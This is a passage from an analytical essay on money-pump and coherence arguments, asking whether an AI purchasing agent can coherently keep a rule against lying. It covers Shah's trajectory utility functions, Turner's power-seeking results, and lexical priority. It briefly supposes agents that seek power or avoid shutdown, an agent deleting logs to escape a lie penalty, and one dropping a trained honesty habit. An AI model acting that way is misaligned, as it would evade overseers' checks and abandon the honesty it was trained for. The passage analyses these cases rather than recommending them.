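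An honesty rule can have the same flaw. Suppose the buyer expects to order 1,000 tonnes of cardboard next year, and the supplier gives bigger discounts for bigger forecasts. A forecast of 1,040 tonnes earns $3,000 and one of 1,080 earns $6,000. The designer tells the buyer to prefer the more accurate of any two forecasts, but to treat forecasts less than 50 tonnes apart as equally accurate and choose the one with the bigger discount. The buyer then prefers 1,040 to 1,000, and 1,080 to 1,040. But it prefers 1,000 to 1,080, because those two are 80 tonnes apart and 1,000 is more accurate.

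A broker who charges $100 per change can lead a naive buyer from 1,000 to 1,040 to 1,080 and back to 1,000, collecting $300. A buyer with foresight sees that it would pay to return from 1,080 to 1,000, so moving to 1,080 would leave it at 1,000 and $300 poorer. It prefers to stop at 1,040, having paid $100. Many philosophers concluded from decision trees like this that foresight defeats money pumps. Rabinowicz argued for this view in 1995 but found a counterexample two years later.

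In Rabinowicz's version, the broker is a persistent exploiter who makes three offers whatever happens and repeats any offer that the buyer refuses. The buyer knows the whole plan from the start and reasons backwards. It will accept the final offer, since no more will follow, and it finds that it would accept the second offer too. If it refuses the first offer, it will therefore make two changes and end at 1,080, whereas if it accepts, it will make three and end at 1,000. It prefers 1,000 to 1,080 even after paying another $100, so it accepts all three offers and loses $300.

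Gustafsson points out a weakness in this pump. To work backwards, the buyer has to predict what it would do at forks that it could reach only by making a mistake. But if it had already made one mistake, why should it trust itself not to make another? Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" avoids the problem. Applied to the forecasts, it has the broker make these offers in order, with each one depending on the buyer's refusal of the one before:

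- Pay $100 to keep the 1,000-tonne forecast and end the dealings.
- Change to 1,080 for free.
- Change to 1,040 for free.

If the buyer reached the 1,040 offer, it would accept, because it prefers 1,040 to 1,000. The 1,080 offer is therefore a choice between 1,080 and 1,040, and the buyer would take 1,080. So refusing to pay the $100 leads to 1,080. The buyer prefers 1,000 with $100 gone to 1,080, so it pays at once. It could have kept the 1,000-tonne forecast for free by refusing all three offers.

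The recommended choice ends the dealings immediately, so Gustafsson can argue by contradiction. Suppose the buyer could reach the 1,040 offer without making a mistake. It would still trust its own judgement, so it should have taken 1,080, and refusing was a mistake. Now suppose it could reach the 1,080 offer without a mistake. It would take 1,080, but it should have paid the $100 instead, so refusing to pay was also a mistake. The buyer can therefore avoid a mistake only by paying. Gustafsson also shows that by adding more rounds, an exploiter could get more than $1,000,000 out of an agent whose preferences don't change as it pays.

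The designer can easily repair the forecast rule by judging each forecast against the truth instead of the other forecasts, and allowing anything within 50 tonnes of the expected order. The buyer then ranks 1,040 first, 1,000 second and 1,080 last. It refuses to pay the $100, refuses 1,080 and takes 1,040 for free. If the designer wants no exaggeration at all, the buyer can rank 1,000 above both others, and it will refuse all three offers.

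### Extending the pump to Transitivity

Cycles are only one way to violate Transitivity. Suppose a buyer prefers Ohio cardboard to Quebec cardboard, and Quebec to Texas, but is indifferent between Texas and Ohio. These strict preferences don't form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump does not work without changes.

The simpler of Gustafsson's two ways to create a cycle is to add a small fee to Ohio. If the fee is small enough, the buyer still prefers Ohio with the fee to Quebec. But the fee breaks the tie between Ohio and Texas, so the buyer now prefers Texas to Ohio with the fee. This creates a cycle that the broker can exploit. Gustafsson admits that the tie-breaking step is a special case of Transitivity, so someone who rejects the axiom might reject the step too.

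The other method uses lottery tickets. Exactly one of three events will happen, and each ticket specifies which cardboard the buyer gets in each event.

| Ticket | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Ohio | Quebec | Texas |
| Blue | Quebec | Texas | Ohio |
| Green | Texas | Ohio | Quebec |

The red ticket is better than the blue one in events 1 and 2, and the buyer is indifferent between them in event 3, so the buyer should prefer red to blue. By the same reasoning, it should prefer blue to green, and green to red. These strict preferences form a cycle, which depends only on the principle that a ticket is better if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event that might happen.

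Both methods also assume Completeness, which Gustafsson defends with a separate pump. Like the dean's scheme, they need an agent that will pay some small fee to get what it prefers. A less obvious assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that a choice at a fork should depend only on what can still happen from there. Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences must not lead to irrational behaviour in any possible situation, however unlikely.

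This last assumption limits what a designer can learn from the pumps. Gustafsson says he is not claiming that anyone is likely to meet a money pump, or that cyclic preferences usually do harm. A buyer could follow the faulty forecast rule for years and lose nothing if none of its suppliers made the right offers in the right order.

### Keeping to a plan

A resolute buyer could keep the faulty forecast rule and still avoid the Upfront Money Pump. It would plan to refuse all three offers, and would turn down 1,040 at the end even though it prefers 1,040 to 1,000. Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, thinks adopting a plan changes how an agent evaluates its later options, so it no longer wants to depart from the plan.

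Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. If the buyer sticks to its plan while still preferring to abandon it, it acts against a preference that already takes account of everything it cares about. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise. The buyer could make itself unable to abandon the plan, but the original tree did not include that option, and an exploiter could charge a high price for it. Gustafsson also finds it irrational to care about sticking to plans for its own sake, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply once the buyer reaches the later fork.

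Rabinowicz is more sympathetic. On this view, sticking to plans is a useful ability that people have to different degrees, but rationality doesn't require it. Rabinowicz suggests that agents should choose among the plans they expect to carry out. An agent with strong self-control will have more of these plans to choose from.

Under the rule against lying, the buyer's choice depends only on what can still happen, as Decision-Tree Separability requires. When R's supplier asks about the rival bid, the buyer refuses to lie because it ranks that lie below returning to P. It would refuse even if it had made no plan or had reached the question by accident. Gustafsson's objections would apply to a rule such as "I do not accept a trade if I could have had something better earlier", which depends on options that are already gone.

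### Hammond's theorem

In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond reached similar conclusions without using an exploiter. He considered an agent that can choose in every finite decision tree and meets two conditions. At any fork, it does what it would do if the tree began there, and its final results depend only on which consequences the tree makes available, not on how the tree arranges them. Hammond proved that such an agent must have a complete and transitive ranking of consequences. When trees include chance, it must also satisfy Independence. If it satisfies Continuity as well, expected utility theory follows.

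The buyer with the faulty forecast rule shows why cycles are impossible under these conditions. Suppose it chooses 1,000 when it can pick any of the three forecasts at once. Now suppose it first decides whether to take 1,080 and, if it doesn't, chooses between 1,000 and 1,040. The same three consequences are available, so it must still end with 1,000. But it takes 1,040 when the only options are 1,000 and 1,040. The same problem arises if it picks 1,040 or 1,080 from all three, because it prefers another forecast to each of them.

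The important condition for the buyer's honesty is that only consequences matter. Two trees could each offer a choice between P and R, where R is an honest deal in the first tree but requires a lie in the second. If a consequence is just a contract and a sum of money, the two trees offer the same consequences. The honest buyer takes R in the first tree and P in the second, so it violates Hammond's condition and the theorem does not apply to it. The buyer can meet the condition if consequences also include its lies, because the trees then offer different consequences.

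The proof works with either description, so a designer cannot use it to choose between them. Anyone using Hammond's theorem against the rule would need a separate argument for excluding lies from the consequences.

### Judging one choice by the whole series

Some philosophers doubt that a bad series of trades shows anything wrong with the preferences behind it. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives the example of someone choosing between three apartments at the same rent. Apartment A is small, with a garden view and a five-minute commute. B is larger and has a beautiful view, but is an hour from work. C is the largest, but has a half-hour commute and looks out on a brick wall. The tenant prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. After moving on paper from A to B and then to C, the tenant pays $25 to go back to A.

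Thoma points out that the tenant took the preferred option every time. Only the series of choices went wrong, and the tenant's preferences among the apartments cannot explain why, because whichever apartment the tenant ends up with, the tenant would have preferred another. By that standard, ending with A and $25 less is no different from ending with C, yet most people would say that only the loss of the $25 was a waste.

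On Thoma's account, preferences among apartments come from more basic desires, such as desires for space, a view, a short commute and money. An agent that pays $25 to end up with the same apartment satisfies its desire for money less well and none of its other desires better. Thoma therefore agrees that falling for a money pump is often irrational. But an agent could keep its cyclic preferences and avoid the loss by going against one of them at the right moment. Thoma thinks the argument for acyclic preferences works only for agents that want stable choice dispositions.

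Thoma's approach also gives a simple way to distinguish exploitation from money given up to follow a rule. A buyer that ends with P and 97, when it could have had P and 100, is no more honest for losing the 3, so that loss is pure waste. If a buyer takes an honest 100 over a dishonest 130, the 30 it gives up is not pure waste, because it has avoided a lie. We can tell these losses apart without knowing how many dollars a lie is worth.

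Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, goes further and denies that a series of actions can be rational or irrational at all. On this view, agents can only choose among the decisions open to them at the moment. Hedden uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit $100,000 at the age of 60. He is a committed leftist but knows he will be just as committed to the right by then. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and his older self will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to donate, whatever the other does, but both would rather keep the money than make two donations that cancel out.

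Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between the nobleman's younger and older selves. If the young man can't control what he will do at 60, neither decision has to be irrational. Hedden does not think this makes all preferences acceptable, and suggests a separate argument against cyclic ones. Preferring A to B requires having more reason to want A than B. Someone who has more reason to want A than B, and B than C, cannot also have more reason to want C than A.

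Applied to the three contracts, Hedden's view puts the naive buyer's mistake in a single decision. If the buyer knew the decision tree and knew that it would not lie, paying for R was a bad decision, and we don't need to judge the series. If it could not have known about the supplier's question, it made no irrational decision. Hedden's objection matters more for the pumps that work on agents with foresight. In the Upfront Money Pump, paying the $100 is sensible given what the buyer expects to do later. Gustafsson accepts this but replies that the argument targets the buyer's preferences, which are why it can't rely on itself to keep the forecast for free.

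These disputes are about whether the agent is irrational, and the manufacturer loses the same amount of money either way. But the disputes still affect the prediction that capable agents will get rid of exploitable preferences. Hedden notes that a harmful attitude can be perfectly rational, and that an agent may rationally want to be rid of it. So an agent might change its preferences just because they lose it money. But a buyer that has foresight and follows the own-lies formula loses nothing to these pumps, so they give it no such reason to change its rule.

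## Whether a preference over whole trajectories makes any behaviour coherent

An agent with the own-lies formula avoids the money pumps because the formula ranks trajectories, which are whole courses of events, including the agent's own acts, rather than states of the world at the end. Such a ranking can put an honest deal above a cheaper dishonest one, but it can also put any other course of events on top, however foolish. If every way of behaving is coherent under some ranking of trajectories, then no agent can fail the coherence test that the honest buyer passed.

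### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that no agent can fail it. Suppose you know an agent's policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. Write h for the history so far and a for an action. The agent then maximises this function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

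The agent earns a point at every step, and an agent that did anything else would earn fewer.

If an agent gets a point for each step on which it follows its policy, and it can affect how many steps there are, it can sometimes score more by departing from the policy. An agent whose policy is to end its dealings after two steps earns 2 points by following it, but it could earn 10 by departing from it once and then following it for ten more steps. Scoring whole trajectories avoids this. A trajectory gets 1 if every action in it follows the policy, and 0 otherwise. If chance plays a part, several trajectories may get 1. An agent that follows the policy has an expected utility of 1, and an agent with any chance of departing from it has less.

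The naive buyer paid a broker three times and ended with the contract it started with. The new function gives 1 to that sequence of payments and 0 to keeping the contract for free, so by this ranking the buyer did as well as it could. The result is suspicious because the first step in building a money pump was to write down the ranking and hold it fixed, whereas this ranking is derived from whatever the buyer does.

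Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches. If it breaks down, the function assigns 1 to the trajectory in which it breaks down at that moment. A robot trying to twitch as often as possible, by contrast, might have a reason to protect itself and find more power.

### Paying to trade in a circle

Bales (2023) shows in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the same trick works on a textbook money pump. A trader starts with an apple and pays a penny each time to swap the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The trader seems to have cyclic preferences and has lost three pennies.

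Bales removes the cycle by attaching a time to each good. The trader prefers a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. These are six different goods, so the preferences don't form a cycle.

Suppose the trader puts a value of two pennies each on a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, and otherwise cares only about money.

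| Swaps accepted | Holdings at times 1, 2 and 3 | Value | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apple, apple, apple | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First only | Banana, banana, banana | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First two | Banana, carrot, carrot | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | Banana, carrot, apple | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The trader does best by accepting every swap. On this account the pennies bought three separate things that the trader wanted, one after another.

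Sometimes an account like this is true. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If the traveller wanted a short stay in Paris, no airline has exploited them. But we can't tell from the trader's swaps alone whether the trader wanted a carrot at time 2 or was just confused.

### States and trajectories

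Whether the trick can be used depends on what counts as an outcome. Ngo compares two definitions in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Under the first, an outcome is a state, meaning the universe at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and a coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value from then on. The past matters only as information about the present and future. Under the second, an outcome is a trajectory, meaning the history of the universe from beginning to end.

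Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, the traveller has wasted $150, since staying in San Francisco was free, but if outcomes are trajectories, the traveller may like round trips. Ngo infers that Yudkowsky, who treats such a traveller as incoherent, can't have meant that outcomes are trajectories.

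Restricting outcomes to states would make the buyer's rule against lying hard to express, because the final state may be the same whether or not the buyer lied. A designer could try to put the lie into the final state by penalising each lie recorded in the buyer's logs. But the buyer could then escape the penalty by deleting the logs, so the rule has to cover what the buyer did, whatever evidence is left.

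Many ordinary goals concern whole trajectories. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a book in every one of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment isn't enough to show whether the author succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo adds that people who follow moral rules seem to care about trajectories, and that almost everyone follows such rules to some extent. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and Ngo knows of no compelling argument that advanced AI systems will.

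Even the restriction to states leaves a loophole, because the traveller ends the trip older and with new memories, and so never returns to exactly the same state. Similarly, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later can still be consistent, because the second offer leads to a state that includes a memory of the refusal. People normally ignore such differences, but the axioms do not require an agent to do so. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences count before the axioms can rule out any behaviour. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the general argument.

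### What the construction proves and what it costs

Shah's construction proves that coherence alone excludes no behaviour, so an agent can keep a rule and still be coherent. The own-lies formula already showed that an expected utility maximiser can follow one rule about its own acts. The construction extends this to every other rule, including rules too complicated for anyone to write down.

The same construction makes any other behaviour coherent too, so a purchasing agent that set fire to the manufacturer's cash would also count as coherent. If we know only that an AI system maximises the expected value of some utility function, we can't predict anything it will do. Bales points out that not knowing the agent's probabilities is as much of a problem as not knowing its utilities. Even if we know that the agent wants to save money, it may burn the cash because it is certain that the bank will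 replace each burnt note with two.

Shah concludes only that anyone who expects capable AI systems to pursue goals needs a further premise, perhaps about how people will build them. Several writers have tried to supply one by limiting which utility functions count.

### What the agent actually prefers

Grace accepts that an observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour, but denies that this makes the behaviour coherent. On this view, coherence depends on how an agent's behaviour fits its actual beliefs and preferences.

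In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $1 more than at the start and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the bot enjoys agreeing to things, or likes prices with certain prime factors. But if the bot really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these two aims differently each time it compares offers, it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

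Grace also compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. An agent's preferences can likewise conflict without any sign of it in its current behaviour. Grace goes on to argue for a general force towards coherence, but the point about whose preferences set the standard doesn't depend on that argument.

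On this reply, coherence again excludes some behaviour, and Shah's function can't be used to defend most foolish agents. But it is hard to find out what an agent prefers. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature without any.

The reply also doesn't limit what an agent may prefer. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. The creature is coherent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. By the same reasoning, a buyer can coherently care about whether it lies.

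### Whether the goals were known all along

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay were still arguing in 2025 about whether Shah's construction affects it. His defenders hold that he never meant to derive an agent's goals from coherence. His examples usually state or imply what the person wants, and he grants that someone may prefer some particular apples to others. Alice trades away three apples for nothing, but we know she wants apples, so his defenders consider it irrelevant that she might enjoy the trading.

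On this reading, coherence arguments apply only once we know roughly what an agent wants. We know what other people want from our own minds and from what they tell us. Yudkowsky's defenders think we could also narrow down the goals of an advanced AI system, because it will be useful at certain tasks and able to get around many kinds of obstacles, and few sets of goals would explain that.

Critics answer that in this case the argument depends mostly on its assumption about the system's goals. Yudkowsky expects people to be unable to spot a powerful AI system's blunders, but they would need to know the system's goals to recognise a blunder. Anyone who assumes that the system cares only about the future state of the world has already assumed most of the conclusion that it will drop any rule about its own acts.

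The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a utility function can cover trajectories. They disagree mainly about what Yudkowsky took for granted. To know the domain of the purchasing agent's goals, we would have to know whether it cares about lying. If its designer successfully trained it to save money without lying, a description of its goals that mentions only money is false.

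One way to make "known domain" precise is to treat two trajectories as the same outcome unless someone who builds, trains or selects agents might care about the difference. Nobody is likely to care which of two random sequences of twitches a robot performs, so they count as one outcome and any utility function must give them the same utility. Manufacturers and regulators care whether a purchasing agent lies, so an honest deal and a dishonest one remain separate outcomes.

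### Whether the utility function helps to predict the agent

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses a connection. We can model anything as an expected utility maximiser, but this is a good idea only for some things. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it would be much quicker to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win.

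Fernandez compares two computer programs that predict what the twitching robot will do. One just prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that Shah's function scores as 1. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. The lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes them by at most a fixed amount.

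In the discussion below the post, Shah objects that anyone who used this to argue that AI is dangerous would have to say the same of laptops. Many people have no better way to predict a laptop than to treat it as if it wanted something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter replies that a mouse is also an agent but isn't dangerous, and that the danger grows with how powerful an optimiser the system is according to the model that best predicts it.

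The laptop is mainly a problem for the version of the test that depends on what the observer knows. A program that predicted a laptop in detail would probably model its circuits and software without any reference to goals. Another commenter raises a more practical difficulty. Applying the test to a proposed AI design seems to require working out how the system would behave, and anyone who could do that could check directly whether it would deceive people.

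### Whether an agent could learn the utility function

Anyone who attributes a preference over trajectories to an AI system can also be asked to write down the utility function, which may turn out to be too complicated for any training process to produce. Bales mentions simplicity as one possible limit on utility functions, either because simple functions are easier to compute or because successful agents may tend to favour simplicity.

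Suppose a robot randomly twitches or keeps still at each of 1,000 moments. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and most of them have no description much shorter than 1,000 binary digits. A utility function that rewards exactly one of these sequences has to specify that sequence. The robot itself may be very simple and easy to build, perhaps a random number generator wired to a motor, but its supposed utility function would be very hard to learn.

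The own-lies formula adds one short term to the buyer's goal of saving money. The term is more complex than it looks, because the buyer must keep track of what it believes, what it asserts and what it is trying to make the supplier believe. A capable negotiator has to track most of this anyway. But U = m is still simpler than U = m − 50 × (my lies), so a preference for simplicity counts slightly against the rule.

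Simplicity may also count in favour of the wrong rule. The all-lies formula does not need to specify whose lies matter, which could make it slightly simpler than the own-lies formula. A designer who wants the own-lies formula should therefore train the buyer on cases like the freight agent's, where the two formulas give different results.

An appeal to simplicity can't show that capable agents will care only about outcomes. Another of Shah's examples is an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". A utility function that gives it a point for each "A" is very short, but depends only on the agent's actions.

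### Power-seeking over states and over histories

Much of the worry about expected utility maximisers concerns power. Almost any goal seems to give an agent a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. In *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, Turner shows that whether coherence supports this worry depends on what the agent's preferences are about. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.)

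Turner takes a utility function and reassigns its values among the outcomes in every possible way. In the settings that Turner's earlier power-seeking theorems cover, most of the resulting functions give the agent a reason to seek power.

For example, an agent might choose twice between pressing a left button and a right button. If it presses left first, it loses control of a machine, which ends in state X whatever the agent presses next. If it presses right first, its second press decides whether the machine ends in state Y or Z.

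Suppose the agent cares only about the final state and ranks the three states without ties. In four of the six possible rankings, the best state is Y or Z, so the agent presses right and keeps control.

Suppose the agent cares about the whole sequence of presses. There are four sequences (left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right) and 24 ways to assign four different utilities to them. In exactly half of these, the best sequence begins with left, so the agent has no general tendency to keep control.

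Turner concludes that where the power-seeking theorems apply, coherent preferences are evidence that an agent will try to stay alive and keep its options open. But if its preferences are over action-observation histories (complete records of what it does and perceives), we can't predict anything about what it will do from their coherence alone.

This doesn't make the buyer safe. Turner's result about histories concerns utility functions in general, and the own-lies formula is an unusual one. Its first term rewards savings however they come about, and a buyer with more control over its suppliers could probably save more. The second term adds little reason to seek power, since a buyer that has been switched off tells no lies. The all-lies formula adds more reason, because a buyer that controlled the freight agent could stop it from lying.

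### Differences that justify a preference

Philosophers faced the same problem before AI researchers did. John Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Otherwise, a rational agent must be indifferent between them, and they count as the same outcome under the axioms.

In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone to the mountains, but not if the alternative were Rome. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other, his preferences are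 not cyclic.

The test requires Bales's trader to have a reason for wanting a carrot at time 2 in particular, such as needing one for lunch. If only the time has changed, a banana at time 1 and a banana at time 2 are the same outcome, and the trader's preferences are cyclic again.

One objection to Broome's test is that expected utility theory was supposed to work for any preferences, without judging whether they are reasonable. Someone who thinks no preference is unreasonable in itself will reject the test. But they can then criticise the trader as incoherent only if they limit redescription in some other way, such as Grace's appeal to the preferences an agent actually has.

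### Honesty and twitching under each test

The tests give different results for the honest buyer and the random twitcher.

| Test | Rule against lying | Random twitching |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function fits the behaviour | Passes | Passes |
| The function matches the agent's actual preferences | Passes if the buyer cares about not lying | Fails unless the robot wants that exact sequence |
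| The function helps to predict the agent | Passes if the buyer looks for honest alternatives | Fails |
| An agent could plausibly learn the function | Passes | Fails |
| The function's distinctions justify a preference | Passes if an agent's own lies matter specially | Fails |

On the second test, two buyers with equally honest records can get different results. One cares about not lying, so signing at $100,000 suits its preferences. The other cares only about savings but still tells the truth out of a habit left over from training. Each time the habit stops it from inventing a bid, it loses $8,000 by its own standards, so it has a reason to drop the habit.

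The prediction test depends on what the buyer does when it can't lie. A buyer that follows the own-lies formula will look for other ways to save, such as offering a longer contract or finding a real rival bid. The formula predicts these moves even in negotiations nobody has seen before. If the buyer's honesty instead consists of a filter that blocks the words "rival bid", a description of the filter would predict its behaviour better than the formula would, including that it invents "another offer".

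Broome's test restricts the content of a rule more than the other tests do. A buyer that refused to lie only on Tuesdays could have a short utility function, care sincerely about Tuesdays and be easy to predict. It would still fail Broome's test, unless something about Tuesdays made lying worse. The test also rules out an easy fix for the faulty forecast rule, which gave the buyer cyclic preferences. A designer could remove the cycle by treating a forecast of 1,080 tonnes as a different outcome depending on which forecast came before it. But the earlier forecast doesn't affect how misleading the new one is, so it gives the buyer no reason to rank the two cases differently.

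In the packaging deal, the rule against lying passes easily, because most people would accept that deceiving a supplier is a reason to think worse of a deal. The freight example is harder, because the buyer prefers two lies by the freight agent to one lie of its own. Someone who thinks that only the number of lies matters will deny that who tells them can justify a preference. That is a moral claim about whose lies matter, and money-pump arguments don't support it.

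## Setting the weight of the rule when outcomes are uncertain

Money-pump arguments allow a designer to make the buyer care about its own lies, but they restrict more tightly how the buyer may weigh a chance of lying against money. In the packaging deal, the buyer knows there is no rival bid, but a purchasing agent is less sure about most of what it says. It might tell a supplier that the factory will need 1,000 tonnes next year, or that another firm's quote is still open, and either statement could be false.

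Strictly speaking, a buyer lies only if it believes its statement is false, so a buyer that was 60% sure of a rival quote could state it as fact without lying. Suppose the designer widens the rule so that the buyer breaks it whenever it presents something false to a supplier as fact. Each statement then has some probability p of breaking the rule, and the designer has to decide how much money, if any, can justify a given p.

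### A finite weight

The own-lies formula subtracts 50 for each lie, so the expected deduction for a statement with probability p of being false is 50 × p. For a 1% chance, the deduction is 0.5, equivalent to $500, and the buyer will make the statement if it expects to save more than that. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends this treatment for moral reasons in general. If a breach that is certain to occur counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of that breach counts against it with weight p × W.

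A buyer that calculates in this way satisfies all four axioms. But any saving above $50,000 will buy a certain lie.

Raising the weight of the rule against lying also makes an agent avoid smaller risks of lying. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, imagines a moral constraint that you may not break even to save a million lives. You can now save ten thousand lives only by doing something that a few morally sensitive people think a constraint of this kind forbids, and you put the chance that they are right at 1%. If breaking the constraint is worse than losing a million lives, a 1% chance of breaking it is worse than losing ten thousand, so you must let them die. Pruss finds this very implausible. In the buyer's case, raising the penalty from 50 to 50,000 would make a definite lie as bad as losing $50 million. The buyer would then give up a $4,000 saving to avoid stating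 a delivery date it was 99.99% sure of, because the 0.01% chance of being wrong would be as bad as losing $5,000.

The designer could instead cap the value of money. Suppose saving m thousand dollars adds 40m / (m + 100) to the buyer's score, an amount that rises with m but never reaches 40. A lie still subtracts 50, so the buyer will never make a statement that is certain to be a lie, however much it would save, and it still satisfies the axioms. But it will make a very risky statement if the saving is large enough. A 70% chance of a breach subtracts 35, so the buyer will accept that risk to save more than $700,000. The cap also makes the buyer oddly indifferent to further savings once it has saved a lot. A second million dollars adds only 1.7 to its score, so it would not accept a 4% risk of a breach, which subtracts 2, to save that second million.

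*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) gives a harsher example of a cap's effect. Gary's trip to work will save 5 million lives whichever car he takes. One of the cars would save one more life but costs $1 more to drive. If the value of saving lives is capped, and 5 million lives already come close to the cap, the extra life may be worth less to Gary than the dollar.

### Lexical priority

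An infinite penalty for lying does not work, even if the designer wants no amount of money to justify a lie. Barrington explains that a 0.1% chance of an infinite loss is also an infinite loss. The buyer would therefore rate a slightly doubtful remark as no better than an outright lie.

Lexical priority avoids this by scoring each option separately on expected breaches and expected saving. The buyer picks the option with fewer expected breaches and considers the saving only to break exact ties, which are rare. If one wording of a forecast has a 0.5% chance of being false and another has a 0.4% chance, the buyer uses the second, even if it costs the manufacturer $1 million. It would rather send no purchase orders, since it might get a delivery address wrong. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a person with a similar attitude to killing, who has to stay huddled in a corner for fear of causing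 someone's death.

This ranking breaks Continuity, as three outcomes show: an honest deal that saves $100,000, an honest deal that saves nothing, and a breach. Continuity requires that some gamble between the $100,000 deal and the breach be better than the honest deal that saves nothing. No such gamble is better for the lexical buyer, because each includes some chance of a breach.

Lexical priority satisfies Independence. Suppose option A has 0.01 expected breaches and saves $20,000, and option B has 0.03 and saves $90,000. The buyer prefers A because it has fewer expected breaches. Now let a coin toss decide whether the buyer gets the option it chose or some third option, C. Choosing A still gives fewer expected breaches than choosing B, by 0.01 instead of 0.02. Mixing in C shrinks the gap but cannot close or reverse it. The same is true of the savings when expected breaches are equal. Lexical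 priority also satisfies Completeness and Transitivity, so it violates only Continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson has no true money pump.

### Paying a fixed fee for a vanishing risk

*Money-Pump Arguments* presents the "Lexi-Pessimist Pump" as an argument against this kind of ranking. Suppose the buyer has a contract with a small chance of involving it in a breach, and a broker offers to remove the risk for $100. The lexical buyer pays whether the risk is 1%, one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a million, it would spend an average of $100 million for each breach it avoided. A buyer with a finite weight of 50 would pay at most five cents to remove the same risk.

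Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation". The lexical buyer pays for a real reduction in risk, whereas the victim of a true money pump pays for something it could have kept for free, and so loses whatever happens. If the contract would have led to a breach, the buyer's $100 payment avoided an outcome it ranks as worse than losing any sum of money.

Gustafsson argues that the pattern is still irrational. Roughly, his principle is that an agent should not pay an exploiter a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything back. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what you could have kept, but he still finds it compelling. One might object that the payment makes sense for someone who thinks a breach is infinitely bad. Gustafsson answers that such a person should pay any finite amount for the tiniest reduction in the risk of one, which seems fanatical.

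To predict what capable AI systems will do, we need to know whether they would avoid quasi-exploitation, and Bales doubts that they would. A system built to reduce suffering might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. But it would not be easy to swindle. Before handing over £100 for a wild promise, it would check whether another use of the money would do more to prevent infinite suffering, and one probably would. Similarly, the lexical buyer would compare the broker's offer with paying someone to check its facts. The manufacturer should worry less about brokers than about the buyer spending its whole budget on fact-checkers.

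Bales adds that mathematicians have developed models of agents that satisfy the other axioms without Continuity. A theorist who expects AI systems to avoid only guaranteed losses could use one of these models, though it would predict less about their behaviour. On that view, a lexical buyer is under no pressure to give up its rule.

### Ignoring small risks

A more practical fix is to tell the buyer to ignore any risk of a breach below some threshold, such as 1%, and to refuse larger risks whatever the saving. The buyer can then send purchase orders without deliberating at length over the address.

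Small risks add up. Suppose the buyer makes 100 statements, each with an independent 0.9% chance of being false. The rule allows each one. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 60%. Yet the buyer would refuse to make a single statement with a 2% chance of being false.

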